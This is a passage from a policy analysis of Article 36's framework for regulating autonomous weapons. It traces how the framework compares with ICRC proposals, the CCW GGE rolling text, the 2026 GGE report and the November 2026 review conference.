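Allowing fewer shots reduces civilian harm and military gain in the same proportion. The smaller area improves the ratio between them only because the user knew where the military vehicles were. A smaller area chosen at random would contain the same mix on average, so each shot would carry the same risk. Article 36's August paper makes the general point that limits on space and time allow users to have adequate information about the area but do not provide it.

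The rule on intermingling would forbid all four attacks. The user would have to find an area with no civilian vehicles, and the limits on duration and timing would help ensure that none arrived before the strike. A government that rejects this rule would have to explain how such an attack distinguishes between the two kinds of vehicle. Its commanders would also have to judge proportionality. These figures are only a start for that judgment, because they leave out the people inside each vehicle and the military value of destroying one.

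### The duty to verify a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) challenges the reasoning behind the first assertion. It divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that it is the object the weapon is about to strike. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to a particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the shape on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. A sensor-based system has not yet picked an object when the user activates it, so the user cannot complete the duty at that point.

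The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, so people must assess every possible strike before activating a weapon. Sari objects that this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. He would let a machine carry out some or even all of the verification if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. His example of limited delegation is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives onto a match. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the Harpy confirms that a given emitter is a hostile radar. Sari cites Moyes among those who hold the opposite view. In 2016 Moyes described programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives by itself as "an abrogation of human agency with respect to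 the law".

This criticism only partly applies to the first assertion, which is about verifying the risk to civilians rather than each target. A user can establish before launch that an area contains no civilian vehicles without knowing which military vehicle the weapon will strike. But if civilians may be present, a person or a machine has to check the object after launch, and Moyes did not want users to rely on the machine.

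Sari discusses three ways to deal with the same problem for proportionality. The system could send its data to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the proportionality assessment itself, which he thinks AI cannot yet do well enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. He accepts that the law requires human involvement if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. In the engine-heat example, an operator with a video link might therefore have to examine each vehicle even without a new treaty. If the operator also approved each strike, the framework would no longer cover the weapon.

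### Whether existing law is enough

The assertions on area and duration are weak because they would require users to control both "such that human users can fulfil their legal obligations", which users must do anyway. The wording also sets no measurable limit, so one army could allow a search of two square kilometres for ten minutes, another could allow a search of 500 square kilometres for a day, and both could claim to comply.

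Moyes conceded part of this in Article 36's August paper. He called the rules "quite open in their terms" and thought that numerical limits on force would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary, because they would have to cover such a range of systems. But states have accepted such limits before. As the ICRC points out, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object. An inspector can check that limit by counting, even though a weapon with ten submunitions may not be much worse than one with nine.

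Even the open wording would add to existing law. A user who set no limit on area or duration would breach the duty even if the weapon then struck only tanks. The duty may also be easier to accept because it refers to existing obligations. According to Sari, several GGE delegations have complained that a requirement of human judgement and control is too vague and does not clearly reflect an existing rule. Moyes's wording could also be called too vague, but it largely avoids the second complaint.

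His main reply was that states confident in existing law had not shown that they interpreted it the same way. He observed in Article 36's August paper that some of them might already have weapons whose profiles match both civilian and military objects, yet they had not told the CCW how they thought the law applied when those objects were intermingled. The disagreements about when an attack starts and whether a machine can verify a target support his point, and the ICRC confirms that states disagree about what limits existing law imposes.

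There is more agreement about practice, however. Boulanin and colleagues describe two groups at a June 2019 workshop that Moyes attended. One expected technology to overcome the legal difficulties eventually, while the other thought that IHL requires human judgement no matter how good the technology becomes. Both accepted that users should control the weapon's settings and its environment, and should be able to supervise it or intervene.

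Moyes's reply also creates a difficulty for his own proposal, because governments that interpret their legal obligations differently will also disagree about how much control they need to fulfil them. Putting the duty in a treaty would not settle this unless the treaty also gave numbers or agreed examples. Questions about specific cases could help to produce such examples. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) uses a method close to Moyes's in its *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026), which pairs realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea with questions about compliance with IHL. If governments published their answers, others could see whether they interpret the law in the same way.

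### Weapon reviews

Some governments argue that national weapon reviews are enough to prevent unlawful uses of autonomy. Under article 36 of Additional Protocol I, each party must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In 2017 the organisation Article 36 suggested questions for these reviews. Reviewers would ask whether a commander can limit where and for how long the weapon operates enough to evaluate possible strikes, whether people understand the weapon's physical effects, and what the system reports back after launch. They could then find out, before a weapon enters service, whether it allows its users to meet most of the seven duties. The organisation also wanted a new review if, for example, an armed force reconfigured a drone to take firing instructions from a separate computer system instead of a person.

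But reviewers test a weapon only against existing rules. In Article 36's August paper, Moyes pointed out that no explicit rule covers a system that develops its own target profiles, so a reviewer might approve one. Each state conducts its own reviews, so the reviews do not produce a shared interpretation of the law. Reviewers also consider a weapon's normal or expected use, while commanders choose the area, duration and number of shots for a particular attack. A weapon that detects engine heat could pass a review for use against tank columns in an empty desert and still be unlawful to use on a busy road.

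The ICRC derives the limits it recommends from existing law, so it thinks a rigorous national weapons review should already lead states to impose many of them. But it agrees that reviews cannot replace international rules. Article 36 proposed combining the two. A treaty would require human control and provide guidance on how to assess it, and national reviewers would apply that guidance to each new weapon. For this to work, the guidance would have to be specific enough for reviewers in different countries to reach the same conclusion about the same weapon.

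## Comparing treaty proposals and state positions with the framework

The framework can also serve as a checklist for reading proposals from other organisations and governments. On scope, the reader can check whether the text leaves out some weapons, by name or through a word such as "lethal", and whether nominal human approval is enough to escape the rules. On prohibitions, the main checks are for bans on targeting people and on systems that users cannot control. A clause that forbids using autonomous weapons in breach of IHL adds no new prohibition, because such use is already illegal. On duties, the checks are whether the text limits area, duration and number of strikes, whether it requires users to understand the weapon, and whether it says states "must" or only "should" do these things.

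A single statement rarely covers all of the framework's questions. In late 2023, for example, Australia told a United Nations committee that it wanted the GGE to elaborate "prohibitions and regulations" based on IHL. This was a change from 2019, when it saw no need for further law. But Australia did not specify in the statement which weapons it would prohibit, or whether the prohibitions would add anything to IHL.

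Even a close match does not show that Moyes's note influenced a text. A citation is the best evidence. Shared wording is also evidence if the words are unusual and Moyes used them first. The text must also be later than the note, and no other source should explain the match equally well. This last condition is hard to meet for the basic structure, which combines prohibitions and restrictions. The CCW's full title already refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions", so diplomats did not need Article 36 to suggest the combination.

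### What states submitted in 2020

Article 36 made the first such comparison. In *'Autonomous' weapons* (October 2020), its researcher Elizabeth Minor set out the framework, citing Moyes's note. She searched 30 commentaries and working papers that states had sent to the CCW that year for material that could support each part of the framework.

She found the most material on duties. At least 14 commentaries mentioned limits of time and space, and more than ten raised predictability or foreseeability. Switzerland proposed limiting target profiles according to the operational environment, the United States discussed false positives, and France framed the issue in terms of individual attacks. Several states also accepted the general structure. In a joint commentary, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand acknowledged that a set of rules could combine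 positive and negative obligations.

Support for the prohibitions was less direct. Cuba, Panama, Portugal and the Non-Aligned Movement opposed letting machines make decisions about human life and death, while Spain, Sweden and the nine states suggested limiting the types of target. A government could hold either view without accepting a ban on targeting people, for instance by arguing that the officer who switches on a sentry gun has made the decision. On scope, Minor named only Switzerland and the ICRC as supporting a broader range of systems or a less limited definition at the September 2020 GGE meeting.

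In an endnote, Minor cautioned that her references did not necessarily mean that a country supported Article 36's proposals "in whole, in part (or in any way)". She did not report that any of the 30 submissions cited Moyes's note. Her paper is useful for finding governments that might accept a particular rule, but it is not evidence that they took the rule from Moyes.

However, she also found that at least 14 commentaries suggested technical means of control, such as supervision, recall or self-destruction. None of Moyes's seven assertions requires these, and Minor argued that states should first agree on general principles of human control. Later proposals still included technical controls, so they followed other sources on this point.

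### The campaign's treaty elements

In November 2019, the same month Article 36 published Moyes's note, Stop Killer Robots adopted a list of elements for a treaty, which the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School had drafted. In *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (2020), Bonnie Docherty, who taught at the clinic and also worked for Human Rights Watch, explained that the treaty would apply to any weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, citing the note for this point.

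That is the clearest documented trace of the note in another treaty proposal, but it concerns only the scope and appears in Docherty's explanation of June 2020. The elements also differ from the framework. They begin with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, and they cover policing as well as war. Their prohibitions focus on future, fully autonomous weapons. Their ban on targeting people is more tentative, since Docherty wrote that the prohibitions "could extend" to systems that represent people through data such as weight, heat or sound.

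The two proposals appeared in the same month, so their dates cannot show which influenced the other. The people behind them also worked together. Moyes coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2024, and in September 2025 Minor delivered the coalition's statement on scope, published as *Box I* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), to the GGE. It is more plausible that colleagues developed the proposals in parallel than that one group copied the other.

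### The ICRC's position

The ICRC's position of May 2021 matches the framework most closely. The ICRC had called for international limits since 2015 but had left open whether they should be law. In 2021 it recommended new binding rules for the first time (ICRC, 2021). It proposed to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and the use of autonomous weapons against people, and to regulate the rest. Its description of autonomous weapons is also close to Moyes's and uses the term "target profile".

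The citations in the ICRC's paper do not show that Article 36's framework influenced it, although the paper's timing and structure are consistent with influence. The paper cites Article 36 once, for Brehm's *Targeting people*, as an example of ethical concerns in civil society, and does not cite the framework note. The ICRC attributes its position to its own earlier analyses, including its 2020 report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and to discussions with states and experts. It had already made proposals on predictability, types of target, duration, scope and supervision.

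The shared term "target profiles" is also weak evidence, because Britain and the GGE's chair had both used it in the first half of 2019, before Moyes published either of his papers. He also took part in the June 2019 workshop for the Stockholm report, so ideas could have travelled in either direction.

In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, its response at the time, Article 36 saw "an emerging consensus on the structure of response". It noted a similar structure in its own work, the campaign's elements and an opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee. The French opinion is significant because the committee advised a government that had resisted a broad scope, yet it also concluded that some systems were unacceptable and others needed regulation.

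The ICRC's list of duties is stricter than Moyes's. It suggests using the permitted weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships or radars, and only in places without civilians. It also calls for effective supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon in time. The ICRC's ban applies to machine learning depending on whether people can understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. Article 36 (2024) took much the same approach in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, arguing that states should agree on the rule first and then evaluate whether a particular machine-learned profile of a tank complies with it. That position is closer to the 2019 note than to the leaflet that placed such profiles among the prohibited systems.

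The spread of the phrase "meaningful human control" is better evidence of Article 36's influence, although it shows the organisation's wider influence and not that of its 2019 note. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations referred to "human control and judgement", but in November 2026 the ICRC used the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to urge states to preserve "meaningful human control". Article 36 had promoted the phrase since 2013, and Docherty reported in 2020 that many states and experts already preferred it.

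The table compares these two proposals with the GGE's rolling text of December 2025.

| Part of the framework | Campaign's elements (2019) | Red Cross position (2021) | Rolling text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scope | Yes, all weapons that select and engage targets by sensor processing | Yes, including some weapons already in use | Mostly, but under the label "lethal" |
| Ban on targeting people | Possibly, where data such as weight or heat represent people | Yes | No, though states "should" restrict use to military objects |
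| Ban on uncontrollable systems | Yes | Yes, if people cannot understand, predict and explain the effects | Partly, if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
| Limits on area and duration | Yes, as components of control | Yes | Yes, as something states "should" do |
| Limit on number of strikes | Not listed | Yes, as part of "scale of use" | Yes, as something states "should" do |
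| Users understand the system | Yes | Yes, through the ban on unpredictable systems | States "should" ensure it through testing and training |
| Ability to intervene or deactivate (not in the note) | Yes, as a component of control | Yes | Deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, as something states "should" ensure |

### The two-tier approach and the rolling text

By 2023, a group of mostly Latin American states had proposed a draft protocol to the CCW, and Australia and several partners had submitted draft articles. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE's report for that year called for limits on types of target, duration and scope. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 described the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, as the predominant one in international discussions. It also wrote that it had promoted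 a structure with both prohibitions and positive obligations. This is a fair description of its work, but it does not establish that governments adopted the structure because Article 36 promoted it.

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. Almost any clause that resembles the framework therefore has several possible sources. One such clause, in the July 2024 draft, ruled out weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and control. It can be traced to the draft articles by Australia and its partners, which Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* credited as the source.

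Article 36 circulated those comments informally to help delegations prepare their talking points. A diplomat who used them would have had no reason to mention their source. The rolling text does not cite anyone's proposals, so the lack of a reference to Moyes does not rule out this kind of influence, which only the delegates could confirm.

The organisation welcomed the July draft's description of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. Like Brehm in 2019, it saw no need for the word "lethal". It also supported a sentence that included weapons requiring only nominal human input, because this would close a loophole.

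The draft also excluded mines. Article 36 objected that mines fall within the description, but acknowledged that the Mine Ban Convention already prohibits anti-personnel mines and that other rules and discussions deal with the rest. The dispute has little practical effect on mines, but excluding them by name suggests that states can remove a familiar weapon without showing that it works differently. The December 2025 text no longer contains this exclusion, although it allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

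In early 2025, Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* identified two major gaps in the draft. The draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its effects in the context of use, and it did not deal properly with weapons that target people. Article 36 still thought the draft could serve as a basis for negotiations and that its combination of prohibition and positive obligation had wide support.

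The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS partly fills the first gap by recommending testing, guidance and training so that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The second gap remains. One clause recommends restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which would exclude people if states followed it literally. But it is one of several measures for ensuring human control, and its stated purpose is to protect civilians, so a government could argue that it does not cover attacks on soldiers.

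Other parts became weaker between the two versions. The July 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement" and stated that states "must" limit types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. By December 2025 the draft no longer included the separate prohibition or the sentence on nominal human input, and the limits had become measures that states "should" take. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants complained in early 2026 that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was also missing. Article 36 had predicted in July 2024 that states would weaken the text.

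Support for negotiating grew nonetheless. Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number rose to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states and others joined, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. These governments endorsed the text, which contains prohibitions and duties, as a starting point. This did not mean they endorsed Moyes's version, because the text lacked his ban on targeting people.

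### The GGE's final report

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The most interesting part for the framework is paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day the group's understanding that the test is what a system "is capable of", regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A state therefore cannot take a weapon out of the characterisation simply by calling it defensive.

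The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". Setting a category in advance does not exclude a system that determines for itself which objects within that category to strike. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.

This is close to Moyes's distinction between applying force to a chosen target and applying it to whatever matches a description. The two could give different results for a munition sent against a convoy that an officer has identified, if its sensors then select which trucks to hit. The officer has chosen a specific group under the chair's explanation, but the result under Moyes's test would depend on whether looking at the convoy counts as evaluating the data for each strike.

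States agreed on the report's wording but not on its legal effect. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflected only obligations each state already had, and that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed the characterisation, prohibitions and regulations related to IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He also mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, which partly meets Article 36's demand, but he did not mention a ban on targeting people. Austria regretted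 that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the group's report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The group's report recommended only that the review conference endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of an instrument, and decide by consensus on future work.

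### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. All but Panama had signed the 2020 joint commentary accepting a combination of positive and negative obligations. A core group of states had therefore supported a two-tier treaty for six years, while the number of other supporters had grown.

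About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning.

The parties agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. They also struck the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, although the convention's title contains nearly the same words. This was the most important change for a comparison with the framework, because the phrase would have committed the talks to the two-tier structure without settling what to ban. Under the final wording, governments can negotiate an instrument that contains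 no prohibitions.

The Guardian described the outcome as a collapse, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described it as progress towards an agreement. Both descriptions have some basis. The GGE's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", so working on the instrument itself is a step forward. But the seven states had asked for a binding treaty, and any party can still block the text.

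The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supported new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials thought states should be prepared to consider a process outside the current UN framework. Article 36 had urged the same in its July 2024 comments, which named the UN General Assembly as a possible route to a treaty that no single state could block.
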